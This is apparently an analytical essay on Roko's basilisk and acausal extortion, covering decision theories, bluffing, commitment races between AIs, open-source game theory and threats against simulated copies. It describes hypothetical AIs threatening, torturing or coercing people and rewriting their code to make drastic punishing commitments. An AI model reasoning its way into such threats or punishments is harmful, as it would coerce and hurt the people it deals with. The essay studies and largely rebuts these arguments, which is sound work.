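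Gauthier makes an exception for policies. A firm that always retaliates when competitors cut their prices may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than if it had never had the policy. In that case, he says, retaliating is rational even when it loses money. A basilisk with many hearers resembles this firm, since punishing one hearer who didn't help is a loss, but the policy may have led others to help. However, the firm adopts its policy while its competitors are still deciding what to charge, whereas the later agent adopts its policy after all the help has arrived. The agent can claim that it would have had less help without the policy only if it already accepts the kind of connection between policy and prediction that logical decision theories assume.

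Parfit (2001) argues in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* that an act can be irrational even if it comes from a useful disposition. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threatening him is useless. Parfit holds that it is rational to take the drug, but that the man still acts irrationally when he burns his own manuscripts under its influence. Similarly, it might be useful for an agent to be disposed to punish, even if carrying out the punishment would be irrational.

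Parfit also remarks that it is best to *appear* to have a useful disposition while remaining free to ignore it. Gauthier had already argued that people are too "translucent" for this, because others can partly see what they intend. Whether the later agent has a reason to punish therefore depends on how well its hearers can tell what it intends to do.

### The bluffing objection

Yudkowsky's 2014 reply to Roko's argument centred on this question. An AI that can influence hearers would most prefer that they believe in the punishment and help because of it, without the AI using any resources to punish anyone. The equivalent move in the prisoner's dilemma is to persuade the other player to cooperate and then defect. This fails against an exact copy, who would do the same, but works against someone with only a vague picture of her opponent, because her picture will be the same whether or not he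 defects.

The threat gives the AI a reason to carry it out only if hearers can tell a real policy of punishing from a bluff. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody on Earth, himself included, had the knowledge to set themselves up for this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. He said there were other obstacles too, but would not describe them in case his reasoning was flawed. Raemon (2023), in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post for anxious LessWrong readers, agrees that vaguely imagining a future AI is not enough. Raemon suggests that a person might need a brain the size of a planet to make a specific, conditional deal with one.

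An AI that does not yet exist cannot show anyone its code, so a reader in 2010 could not check whether it would carry out the punishment. A reader who was frightened then would have been just as frightened if the AI that was eventually built did not carry out the threat.

### What punishing would gain and cost

An example invented for this report shows how much the hearers would need to know. Suppose that 1,000 people hear of the threat, and that it raises the share who help from 1% to 3%. That makes 20 extra helpers. If each is worth 10 units to the AI, it gains 200 units. Punishing the other 970 people uses 0.1 units each, or 97 units, so the AI is still 103 units ahead after carrying out the threat.

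But the AI should compare this with bluffing, not with having no threat. Let *r* be the share of the extra help that it would lose if it were a bluffer. Punishing secures 200 × *r* units that a bluffer would not get, so it is worthwhile only if 200 × *r* is greater than 97, or *r* is greater than 0.485.

| *r* | Net gain from punishing | Net gain from bluffing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 103 | 100 |
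| 0.485 | 103 | 103 |
| 0.1 | 103 | 180 |
| 0 | 103 | 200 |

At the threshold, a real punisher attracts 200 units of extra help and a bluffer attracts 103. Hearers would therefore have to give the real punisher nearly twice as much extra help as the bluffer. Alice could do this, because she would pay the real punisher and ignore the bluffer. People who know the AI only from an argument on a website would respond to both in almost the same way.

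A commenter under Raemon's post asks why the AI needs hearers with such strong knowledge, and suggests that torture might be worthwhile if it makes cooperation even slightly more likely. That depends on how much the AI gives up to carry it out. If the AI gave up 0.001 units per punishment instead of 0.1, the whole policy would take 0.97 units, and an *r* of about 0.005 would be enough to justify it. An AI with vast resources might well give up little by punishing people, so the loss alone cannot rule out the threat.

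*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* proposes that the AI could also save by punishing in only a few universes, picked out by some random feature. If it punished in one universe out of ten, the average cost in the example would fall from 97 to 9.7. But people who heard the argument and understood this would have only a tenth as much to fear. The AI could compensate by making punishments ten times as severe, but it would save nothing if they also cost ten times as much. Rare punishment is also harder to distinguish from a bluff.

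Punishing people could have other, larger downsides for the AI. The same post considers whether a friendlier superintelligence might penalise an AI for torturing people. If this risk reduced the territory the AI could expect to control by even a millionth, the AI would have to weigh that loss against whatever it gained by punishing. The author thinks the expected loss is probably far smaller than a millionth.

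The AI would give up much less by rewarding helpers than by punishing everybody else. *Credible Commitments*, a text on strategy from the University of California, San Diego, explains that a threat is a burden to whoever makes it when it fails to influence the other side, and a promise is a burden when it succeeds. Roko's threat fails with nearly everyone. In the example, the AI would give up 3 units to reward the 30 helpers, at 0.1 units each, against 97 to punish everybody else. If the reward attracted as many helpers, it would be worth offering whenever *r* was above 0.015. A promise can also be a bluff, so hearers would still need some way of telling whether the AI would keep it, but an AI that could be trusted to punish could presumably be trusted to reward.

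### Whether a simple argument is enough

*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that hearers don't need detailed knowledge of the AI, because most of a superintelligent mind has no bearing on whether to torture a human. The decision might depend only on a short argument that people can follow as well as the AI can: if both sides reason that punishing would encourage help, then punishing does encourage help. On this view, a hearer who understands the argument already has a good enough copy of the relevant part of the AI.

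Critch (2023) offers some support for the general idea in *Acausal normalcy*. He says that agents need not simulate each other, because each can write out an argument or a formal proof about the other. This takes less computation and avoids the regress in which a simulation of the other agent has to contain a simulation of oneself.

A short proof about Bob, however, still has to start from facts about Bob, which Alice can take from his code. Roko's readers can prove at most that an AI *of a certain description* would punish, and they don't know whether the AI that eventually exists will fit the description. Two AIs could both understand the short argument, and one might act on it while the other went on to notice that the readers could not have detected a bluff. The readers cannot see whether an AI would take that further step.

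The post considers a version of this problem in which the AI works through the argument for torture in a sealed-off part of its mind, reaches the conclusion a frightened human would predict, and then discards it. The post argues that under a logical decision theory, the AI cannot treat the argument as sound for the human and unsound for itself. If the AI can rightly discard the conclusion, the human was mistaken to accept it. That may be true, but it doesn't give someone who hears the argument a way to find out whether she is mistaken.

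A commenter under the post suggests testing such claims by writing a program. The program would be a utility-maximising agent that reasons its way into believing that a distant blackmailer can threaten it, and the programmer would then inspect each step of the reasoning. The programmer would at least have to specify what the agent knows about the blackmailer and where it got that information.

### What spreading the idea does

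According to the general form of a basilisk-style argument, anyone who passes the idea on gives the later agent more reason to carry out its policy. In the invented example, that is true only if the agent had such a reason to begin with. Ten times as many hearers would bring ten times as much extra help and leave ten times as many people to punish. If *r* is 1, the advantage of punishing over bluffing grows from 103 units to 1,030. If *r* is 0.1, the disadvantage grows from 77 units to 770. Suppose that the threat raises the share of helpers from *a* to *b*, that each helper is worth *v*, and that each punishment costs *k*. Then punishing pays if

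*r* × (*b* − *a*) × *v* > (1 − *b*) × *k*,

and the number of hearers does not appear.

The number of hearers does matter if the policy has a fixed cost. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes a scenario in which the AI scans the internet for people who had thought about it and defied it. Building the tools for that search might take about the same resources for a hundred hearers as for a million. Suppose the fixed cost is 50 units. With *r* = 1, each hearer adds 0.103 units on average to the advantage of punishing, so the policy is worthwhile above about 485 hearers. With *r* = 0.6, each adds only 0.023 units, and it takes about 2,174 hearers. With *r* below 0.485, no audience is large enough. Spreading the idea can therefore make punishment worthwhile, but only for an agent whose hearers can already tell what it will do.

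New hearers may also respond differently from the early ones, because the first people to hear a strange argument about AI are likely to be those who care most about AI. Suppose another 9,000 people hear of the threat, and it raises the share of helpers among them from 1% to only 1.5%. This adds 450 units of help and 886.5 units of punishment. Even with *r* = 1, the total punishment for all 10,000 hearers would then exceed the help gained from the threat, although it was less than the help gained when only the first thousand had heard.

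Some people who hear the threat may react as Roko did and try to stop the AI. If the threat turned 1% of the original thousand into opponents, each doing as much damage as a helper does good, the threat's benefit would fall from 200 units to 100. Punishing would then be worthwhile only if *r* were above 0.97.

### Whether a benevolent agent would punish

Roko's AI was supposed to be benevolent, so it would have a further reason not to punish people: it would care about them. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes a similar argument against nuclear deterrence. By the time a state retaliates, deterrence has failed, so retaliation does terrible harm for no useful purpose. According to this argument, no truly moral agent could understand this and still be ready to retaliate.

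Still, it may be permissible to make a threat that would be wrong to carry out. Finkelstein's example in *Threats and Preemptive Practices* is a military commander who threatens an enemy with disproportionate retaliation. A benevolent AI that took this view would have reason to bluff. But people who knew it was benevolent and understood Kroon's argument would expect it to spare them, so the threat would not work.

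A utilitarian defender of the basilisk can reply that the punishment has a purpose. On this view, the threat persuaded some hearers to help, though not all, because the agent really would punish those who didn't. By a crude count of lives, the benefit of the agent arriving sooner could still outweigh the harm to the people it punishes.

However, the lives saved count in favour of punishing only to the extent that the help depended on the AI's true policy. If *r* is zero in the invented example, the same 20 people would have helped a bluffing AI, and just as many lives would have been saved. The benevolent AI would then be tormenting 970 people for nothing. A selfish AI would only waste some computing power this way, but a benevolent one would be doing what it most wants to avoid, so the bluffing objection is strongest against the AI that Roko had in mind.

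*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* drops the assumption that the AI is benevolent and considers one that only wants to exist in as many worlds as possible. Such an AI would have no moral objection to torture, but it would have just as much reason as a benevolent one to threaten punishment and not carry it out.

### Whether thinking in more detail raises the danger

Roko argued that people who had thought about the punishment were most at risk of it. In an angry reply in 2010, Yudkowsky partly agreed. He wrote that a blackmailing superintelligence could have a motive to follow through only if people thought about it "in sufficient detail", though he doubted that anyone knew enough to do so.

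Information would expose a hearer to the threat if it let her behaviour vary with the AI's real policy, as Alice's does. A hearer may spend a year imagining the AI's character and its methods of torture without learning anything about which AI will exist or what it will do. She would imagine the same things if the AI were going to spare everyone, so her imagining gives it no reason to punish her. Studying decision theory tells her which sorts of agent could gain by punishing, but not which sort will exist. A commenter under Raemon's post points out that understanding a decision theory is also different from being an agent that runs on it.

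Fear can still do some harm, because it makes hearers easier to influence. If the threat in the invented example raised the share of helpers to 10% instead of 3%, it would bring in 900 units and leave 900 people to punish, which would use up 90 units. Punishing would then be worthwhile for the agent if *r* were above 0.1. To this extent, Roko was right to warn that people who give more out of fear strengthen the AI's motive. But if *r* is zero, their extra giving only increases what the AI gains by bluffing.

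Raemon tells readers who can't stop thinking about the subject that if acausal trade is dangerous, they shouldn't think about it, and if it isn't, worrying is mostly a waste of time. This is sensible advice for someone in distress, but it doesn't show whether acausal trade is dangerous, and the answer may change. Another commenter under the post agrees that extortion between humans and AIs probably doesn't work, but worries about what happens once advanced AIs exist. Two AIs might be able to inspect each other's code, as Alice inspected Bob's, which would make bluffing useless. An AI facing such a threat could not assume the threatener was bluffing, and would have to decide whether to give in.

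## Does refusing to give in remove the threat?

A common answer to basilisk-style threats is that nobody gains by threatening an agent who will certainly refuse. In the example of Bob and Alice, Bob's code may or may not have him punish Alice for leaving him no money. If Alice will leave him nothing in either case, code that punishes her costs Bob $10,000 and gains him nothing, so he does better without it. Her refusal therefore protects her even if Bob is far more intelligent than she is.

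Parfit described the same contest in 1984, in *Reasons and Persons*. He imagined people who cannot hide their dispositions from one another. A *threat-fulfiller* always carries out his threats, even when this hurts him, so he can demand the largest share of everything from people who only look after their own interests. The defence is to become a *threat-ignorer*, who never gives in, whatever the consequences for him. A threat-fulfiller who can see this won't threaten an ignorer, because he would have to carry out the threat and would gain nothing.

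Refusing to give in removes the threat only if the threatener can tell who will refuse and acts on that knowledge. The refuser also needs a rule for telling threats from offers. An agent that refused every conditional proposal would never buy anything, and in Newcomb's problem it would miss out on the million, which is available only to people who give up the thousand.

### Telling a threat from an offer

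*Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tries to state the conditions for extortion. The extorter can leave things as they are or make a threat. If threatened, the victim surrenders or resists, and if she resists, the extorter decides whether to carry it out. In extortion, the extorter likes surrender best, while the victim would have preferred to be left alone. Carrying out the threat leaves the extorter worse off than dropping it or never making it.

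*Factors of extortion scenarios* mainly argues that bargaining after a threat is hard to distinguish from ordinary trade negotiation. The two sides haggle over how much the victim will give up to avoid an outcome that is bad for both, and the payoffs are the same as in haggling over the gains from a trade. The post does find other differences, for example in what people who might make threats later learn from the outcome.

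Whether an offer counts as a threat depends largely on what counts as leaving things as they are. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* imagines a man who will pull a drowning child out of a pond only if someone gives him $1,000. The child would drown if he did nothing, so he seems to be offering a service, yet the offer looks like blackmail. When firefighters go on strike, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public.

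Philosophers who write about coercion face the same difficulty. Nozick compared a proposal with what would happen in the normal course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than usual, but is only making them a poorer offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* lists several philosophers, including Alan Wertheimer, who instead use a moral baseline, comparing the proposal with what the proposer ought to do. This gives the right answer about the drowning child, because the man ought to save the child without asking for anything in return. But agents with different moral views will disagree about which proposals are threats.

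LessWrong users have suggested a test for distinguishing extortion from trade between agents who predict each other. A proposal is extortion if the target would be better off with a reputation for refusing such proposals, and trade if she would be better off with a reputation for accepting them. Newcomb's predictor counts as a trader, since people who predictably take one box get rich. Roko's AI counts as an extorter, because it would not want to torment people if the threat could not influence anyone.

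The test has a loophole, because an AI that enjoyed hurting people who had disobeyed it would hurt them whether or not they could respond. Parfit would call its announcement a *warning*, since carrying it out would be worse for the hearer but not for the AI. A reputation for refusing doesn't protect against a warning. An extorter could therefore gain by coming to enjoy cruelty, if its victims could see this before they chose whether to give in. Refusing would not stop AM, the supercomputer in Ellison's story, because it is already full of hate.

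### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares analyze a case in which refusal succeeds. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both herself and her target. She has written a program that will publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, it automatically sends the target a letter, and the target can stop it only by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer predicts her target perfectly and runs the program only if she predicts that the target will pay. Someone who receives the letter must decide whether to pay.

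A causal agent reasons that the program is already running, so she pays to lose $1,000 rather than $1,000,000. An evidential agent also pays, because once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that she will lose $1,000 and refusing is evidence that she will lose $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and sends letters to both. Either agent would gladly have paid beforehand for a way to commit herself to refusing.

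A functional agent compares two possible outputs of her decision procedure when it receives such a letter. If the output is "pay", the blackmailer predicts payment and runs the program, and she loses $1,000. If the output is "refuse", the blackmailer predicts refusal and leaves her alone, and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, so the blackmailer doesn't send a letter.

An imperfect blackmailer will sometimes send a letter to someone who refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that this happens to 0.09% of refusers. Refusing then costs $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000, so the functional agent refuses even with the letter in her hand and ruin certain to follow. With a slightly higher error rate, she pays:

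| Chance that a refuser gets the letter | Average cost of always refusing | Average cost of always paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 |

(The paper gives 0.011% as a rate at which she would pay. This must be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing costs only $110.)

So under functional decision theory, a person should refuse a threat only when the chance that a refuser suffers anyway, multiplied by the harm, is less than the loss from giving in. The worse the threatened harm, the smaller that chance must be. The hearer deciding whether to give her income to an AI project would lose 100 units by giving and an expected 2,000 from the threatened punishment. If *e* is the chance that the punishing AI, should it exist, would punish her despite her policy of refusing, she loses 2,000 × *e* units on average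 by refusing, which is less than 100 only if *e* is below 5%.

Refusal deters the blackmailer so well because a failed threat ruins her too. She gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if the target refuses, so she should run the program only when she is more than 99.9% sure of payment. If she lost only $10 when a threat failed, she should threaten anyone with more than about a 1% chance of paying. An AI that could punish people while losing little itself would be in a position like the $10 case.

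### Whether refusing is rational once the threat has arrived

Levinstein and Soares defended functional decision theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), but many philosophers find its advice about blackmail absurd. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a very reliable blackmailer one dollar, and who will never be in such a position again. The theory tells her to refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz objects that she has already been blackmailed, so avoiding it is no longer an option.

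Parfit thought that refusing, like burning the manuscripts, can be an irrational act that comes from a useful disposition. He imagined a man enslaving him on a desert island by threatening to blow it up. Parfit makes himself a threat-ignorer, which is rational, and the man frees him. One day the man forgets and repeats the threat to get a coconut. Parfit refuses, and the bomb kills them both.

Both sides agree that people who pay do better than people who refuse among those who have received a demand, but that refusers do better among everyone a blackmailer might have chosen, as long as she predicts well. Schwarz accepts that neither side can prove from neutral premises which comparison shows what is rational.

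Deterrence may not depend on which decision theory is right. Schwarz points out that a vengeful agent who follows causal decision theory, and who would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit, also refuses, and blackmailers have just as much reason to avoid her. To be deterred, the blackmailer only has to foresee the refusal, whether it comes from a decision theory, pride or a bad temper.

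### When a precommitment comes too late

Before the blackmail starts, a causal agent that is an intelligent machine could perhaps bind itself by rewriting its own code. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows why this may not be enough.

In the thought experiment *counterfactual blackmail*, a wealthy AI trades on the stock market, and a researcher who can predict it perfectly has obtained its source code. She can release a virus that will cost her and the AI at least $150 million each unless the AI pays her $100 million within a day. She dislikes risk, so she will release it only if she is quite sure that the AI will pay. An AI that follows causal decision theory pays, because once the virus is out it can only choose between losing $100 million and losing at least $150 million. The researcher predicts this, so she releases the virus.

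A causal AI that foresaw this before she took the code would have rewritten itself to refuse. *Policy selection*, a part of updateless decision theory, gives the same result without any rewriting. The AI follows the policy that was best before it saw the virus, which is "never pay". Policy selection also leads Bob to punish Alice when she overlooks his threat.

In *retro blackmail*, the researcher already has the AI's original code, but the AI can still rewrite itself before she decides whether to release the virus. She knows this and takes it into account. It seems obvious that the AI should change its code so that it refuses, because she would foresee the change and give up. A causal AI will not do it. It reasons that the researcher's prediction depends on how the *original* code behaves, and that nothing it does now can affect that:

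- If the original code leads her to predict that the AI will make itself refuse, she will leave it alone, and the change is unnecessary.
- If the original code leads her to predict that it won't, the virus is coming, and the change would turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million.

Soares and Fallenstein calculate that if the AI is certain of the second case, it would even pay $49 million to avoid the change. Policy selection alone doesn't help if the AI still treats the researcher's prediction as independent of its choice. It has to reason that whatever it decides now, the original code leads to the same decision. When they wrote, nobody had a satisfactory formal account of such reasoning. One obstacle is the mathematical falsehood that Schwarz objects to, since in ordinary logic anything follows from such a falsehood.

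An evidential agent has a different weakness: it will pay even when nobody is threatening it. In another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the AI $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real. She then asks the AI for $100 million, explaining that she would ask only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI won't pay. Paying would therefore be evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential AI pays, although paying does nothing to prevent one. It loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for an AI that refuses.

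A person who reads about Roko's basilisk, gets frightened and only then resolves never to give in is in much the same position as the AI in retro blackmail. If a later agent works out what she was like from records made before her resolution, a causal theorist will say that resolving now cannot change those records. But a defender of the basilisk can't easily use this objection, because the later agent has a reason to punish only if its choice counts as connected with what people predicted long ago. If that connection is real, so is the connection between her resolution and a good prediction of it.

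### Commitment races

So far, the threatener has predicted and adapted while the target has held firm. The threatener might try to hold firm instead. Suppose the blackmailer in the mechanical case commits herself to running the program against one refuser in every 500, whatever she predicts. Refusing now costs $2,000 on average. A functional agent who treated this commitment as fixed would pay, so the blackmailer would never have to run the program. If she had foreseen that the agent would refuse despite the commitment, she would not have made it.

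Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this struggle to be the one who holds firm could end in disaster. He considers agents who care only about the consequences of their choices, not about how their options came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and also cowards, because they give in to any credible threat they discover. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out the window wins, since the other driver has to swerve to avoid a crash. If both throw out their wheels at the same time, they crash.

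The outcome of such a race depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, which may differ from the order of events. An agent that commits before learning what others have committed to may get its way even with agents who lived centuries earlier, if they can predict its commitment. Each agent therefore has an incentive to commit while it still knows little, although all of them would be better off if they thought for longer before committing.

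The most worrying case in *The Commitment Races problem* involves two AIs that only want to protect themselves. Each changes its code so that it will heavily punish anyone who bullies it, but they disagree about what counts as bullying. One might use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. Suppose they have ten units of energy to divide, and the second AI can use at most five. The Nash solution gives them five each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first AI 6⅔ and the second 3⅓. If each AI has committed to the rule that favours it, they go to war because together they demand 11⅔ of the ten units.

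People rarely get into such fights, but Kokotajlo thinks AIs might do so more easily. An AI could make a drastic commitment just by changing its code, and others might be able to verify it. He describes his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held" and is not sure the problem is big.

One objection is that commitments only influence agents who notice them. If a driver in Chicken wears a blindfold, her opponent gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that putting on the blindfold can be a commitment too, since it forces the driver to act on whatever she already believed. In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent AI could resist such pressure by making its own commitment before simulating the other side. Within days, the author found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. That left the much weaker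 claim that the proposed solution could stop a slight conflict between two commitments from growing into a disaster.

### The ultimatum-game reply

Yudkowsky thinks that only agents who respond foolishly to a committed opponent would get into commitment races. His example is the ultimatum game, in which two players share $10 if they agree on a division and get nothing if they don't. He considers $5 each fair. If the other player insists on $6, he agrees with a probability slightly less than 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, and so gains nothing by demanding the extra dollar. For any demand *d* above $5, he would agree with a probability just below 5/*d*.

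| Demand | Chance of agreement, just under | Demander's average, just under | Yudkowsky's average, just under |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 63% | $5 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

Committing earlier doesn't help the other player, because the rule's response doesn't depend on when the demand was made. The rule also causes fewer failed deals than flat refusal when two honest agents disagree about what is fair. Under the rule, the AI that considers five units each fair would accept the other's demand for 6⅔ units almost three times in four.

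Under the rule, people should always refuse pure extortion. Roko's AI offers those who hear of it nothing except freedom from a punishment that it would otherwise not want to impose. Its fair share of their income is therefore zero, and so they should agree to pay with probability zero. But this conclusion holds only if they have already classified the AI's demand as a threat.

Other LessWrong users are not convinced. Wei Dai, who has worked on the problem since 2009, doubts that a good solution exists even in theory, and he does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's treatment of one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky replied that he had only described properties a solution must have and could not derive one from first principles.

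Another objection is that an opponent can make demands about the rule itself, by committing to punish anyone whose idea of a fair share differs from its own so that agents who respond to incentives will adopt its idea. Yudkowsky would refuse to reward this too, and he expects sufficiently intelligent agents to do the same. His critics question this, because an AI that starts out believing that most others will adapt to it has a reason to be stubborn, and it may avoid learning more for fear of weakening its position. Nobody has shown that powerful agents will follow the ultimatum rule, though it is a persuasive account of how a sensible agent might behave.

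### What has been proved

Recent formal work gives a clearer answer on whether threats would disappear if agents could read each other's code, which is one part of the dispute. Mechanical blackmail can be simplified to a game where each side makes one choice. Each cell lists the blackmailer's result first.

| | Target's policy is to pay | Target's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Run the program** | $1,000, −$1,000 | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 |
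| **Do nothing** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. This game has one in which the blackmailer runs the program and the target pays, and another in which the target would refuse and the blackmailer does nothing.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. They prove that every equilibrium of the original game that involves no randomising remains an equilibrium when programs play on the players' behalf. The proof replaces each player's choice with a program that ignores what it reads and always makes that choice. Since neither program reacts to the other, a player who submits a different program can change only her own action, and she already had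 no reason to do that.

Perfect transparency therefore does not rule out the outcome in which the blackmailer threatens and the target pays. The target should refuse if the program she faces blackmails only those who will pay, but she should pay if it blackmails everyone. The theorem does not determine which program she will face, and the players in a commitment race compete to settle that. Transparency can also make cooperation possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, Duclaux and colleagues consider a program that cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other player will cooperate. Two copies of this program both cooperate if they can search for long enough proofs, and this too is an equilibrium.

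*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the power to make credible promises "dual-use" because it helps AI systems cooperate but can also enable extortion and brinkmanship. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that commitments that depend on other agents' commitments usually require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

Other researchers try to make threats less harmful without deciding who should give in. One approach is a *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to a game that is certain to leave every player better off. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies improvements that rely on promises, such as not using certain actions, whose violation others could detect by watching the game. Proofs in this field typically assume, for example, that players avoid any option that is worse than another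 whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies a related idea, the *surrogate goal*, to AI agents built on language models. An AI's owner gives it an extra goal she doesn't care about, such as preventing someone from burning their own money. If the AI responds to threats against this goal the same way it responds to threats against her, an extorter can threaten to burn money instead of hurting her, and she isn't harmed if the AI refuses and the extorter follows through. The extorter loses nothing by switching, whereas a policy of never giving in takes away its gains and so gives it a reason to commit to its threat first. But a frightened person can't easily make herself care about burnt money as much as she cares about torture.

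### Whether people can rely on refusal

Humans cannot reprogram themselves, and their resolutions often fail. Wei Dai points out that many people give in to threats of hell, which he regards as bluffs. But someone who hears a basilisk-style argument doesn't need an unbreakable commitment. She only has to keep from helping until the later agent exists, and by then her refusal is complete. Weak human resolve matters mainly because it may lead the later agent to expect that frightened people will often give in, which makes threatening them look more worthwhile.

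Some forum users worry that they considered the threat too seriously before rejecting it, so that their refusal came too late to count. The functional agent in mechanical blackmail has also read and understood the threat, and she still refuses. She is protected because the blackmailer's prediction matches her final decision, however long she took to reach it. Anyone who wants to act as she would have committed to act before hearing the threat has to imagine an earlier self with all her present intelligence but without the knowledge that came with it. Kokotajlo asks how she is supposed to do this, and he knows of no method that works. Someone who simply never pays doesn't have to imagine this earlier self.

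A more serious problem is that the later agent may punish refusers anyway. Kokotajlo concedes that an agent who never gives in to threats can still get hurt, even though nobody profits from hurting it. This could happen if the later agent committed itself before considering how people would respond, or if it applies one policy to everybody. Suppose that Bob faces many people in Alice's position and cannot tell those who would refuse under any policy from those who merely overlooked the line about punishment. With the same payments and costs as before, a policy of punishing everyone who leaves nothing is worthwhile unless more than 99% of the people he faces refuse.

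In that situation, one person's refusal does not protect her. It slightly weakens Bob's reason to threaten anyone, which benefits everyone else, but she alone suffers the punishment. Refusing to pay kidnappers has the same drawback, and most people would probably pay to free a relative. Kidnapping is still rare in most countries, largely because governments suppress it, but agents who deal with each other only through prediction have no government to protect them.

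Roko's readers are in a better position than Bob's victims because so few people respond to the threat. In the earlier example with 1,000 hearers, the threat produced 20 extra helpers. Even if all 20 could tell a real punisher from a bluffer, just 11 refusals among them would make punishing non-helpers a losing policy for the AI.

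## Threats that use simulated copies

Most of Roko's readers will be dead if the AI arrives a century from now, so Roko supposed that it would punish simulated copies of them. A reader who expects this to happen after her death will fear for herself only if she thinks the copy's pain would be hers. Simulated copies can also make a living person unsure whether she is the original. If she suspects that she is already a copy, she can fear for herself without any theory of whether a person and her copy are the same.

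### Punishing the dead

Suppose Ruth hears the argument, does nothing and dies in 2060. In 2100, an AI runs a simulation with her memories and character and torments it. The simulation can suffer only if it is conscious. The prospect of this torment gives Ruth a selfish reason to help only if she should care about the simulation's future as she cares about her own.

On a bodily view of personal identity, Ruth shouldn't fear for a simulated copy as she would for herself. She was a living animal that died in 2060, and the simulation is just a good likeness. On a psychological view, a later person is Ruth if that person's memories and character derive from hers in the right way. Some philosophers say the brain must continue to exist, while others accept any cause, which could include a computer working from records. The psychological view has a problem if the AI runs two copies. One could be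 in agony while the other slept, so they are two people, and they cannot both be Ruth. Parfit concluded from cases like this that what matters is psychological connection rather than identity. Ruth could have this connection with both copies, and it comes in degrees. On his view, she has some reason to fear for each copy, and that reason is weaker if the copy is less like her.

Whether a threat to punish a simulated copy deters someone depends on what she believed while she could still act. If Ruth was sure that the copy would be a stranger, the AI cannot have influenced her through fear for herself, whatever it thinks about identity. For revenge, the punisher's own belief is enough. In Aguirre's *A Simulacrum of Revenge*, a djinn wants a man to suffer over and over, and firmly believes that the computational equivalent of a thing is as good as the thing itself.

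A person who doesn't regard a simulated copy of her as herself might still want to spare it from torture, as she would anyone else. But then an AI trying to coerce her could threaten to torture any simulated person, and would not need to copy her.

### Rebuilding a person from records

If likeness does matter, the AI has to reconstruct Ruth from whatever she left behind. A human brain has something like 100 trillion connections. If Ruth wrote ten million words in her life, at six characters a word, her writings come to about 480 million bits, or roughly one bit for every 200,000 connections. Most of those connections probably have little to do with who she is, and the AI could fill in much of the rest from her genome, other people's memories of her and general knowledge of human beings. Even so, each independent yes-or-no fact that the records leave open doubles the number of possible people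 who fit them. Forty such facts leave about a trillion candidates, who might share Ruth's opinions and turns of phrase but remember different childhoods. The AI could simulate one of them and almost certainly get some of the facts wrong, or simulate them all, which would take about a trillion times as much computation.

The records must also show that Ruth heard the argument and failed to help. A 2014 thread on the community website MetaFilter, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, opens with a report that some LessWrong users had tried to work out how to erase evidence of themselves so that no future AI could reconstruct them. This precaution is logical if the AI needs records, but few people control everything that others have recorded about them.

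The bluffing objection also applies to the quality of the copy. Ruth could not know in advance how accurate it would be, so a crude copy, or none at all, would have frightened her just as much as a perfect one. The AI therefore has no reason to make an accurate copy.

### Which one am I?

A threat to someone who might already be a copy avoids the problem of identity. In Adam Elga's "Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief" (2004), Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, in a situation that feels exactly like his own, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think himself just as likely to be the duplicate as the original, and should therefore surrender. Rolf Nelson, who had proposed deterring hostile AIs in a similar way, wrote in "Adam Elga on deterrence" (2007) that Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this conclusion,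 and guessed that Elga himself would not really have surrendered.

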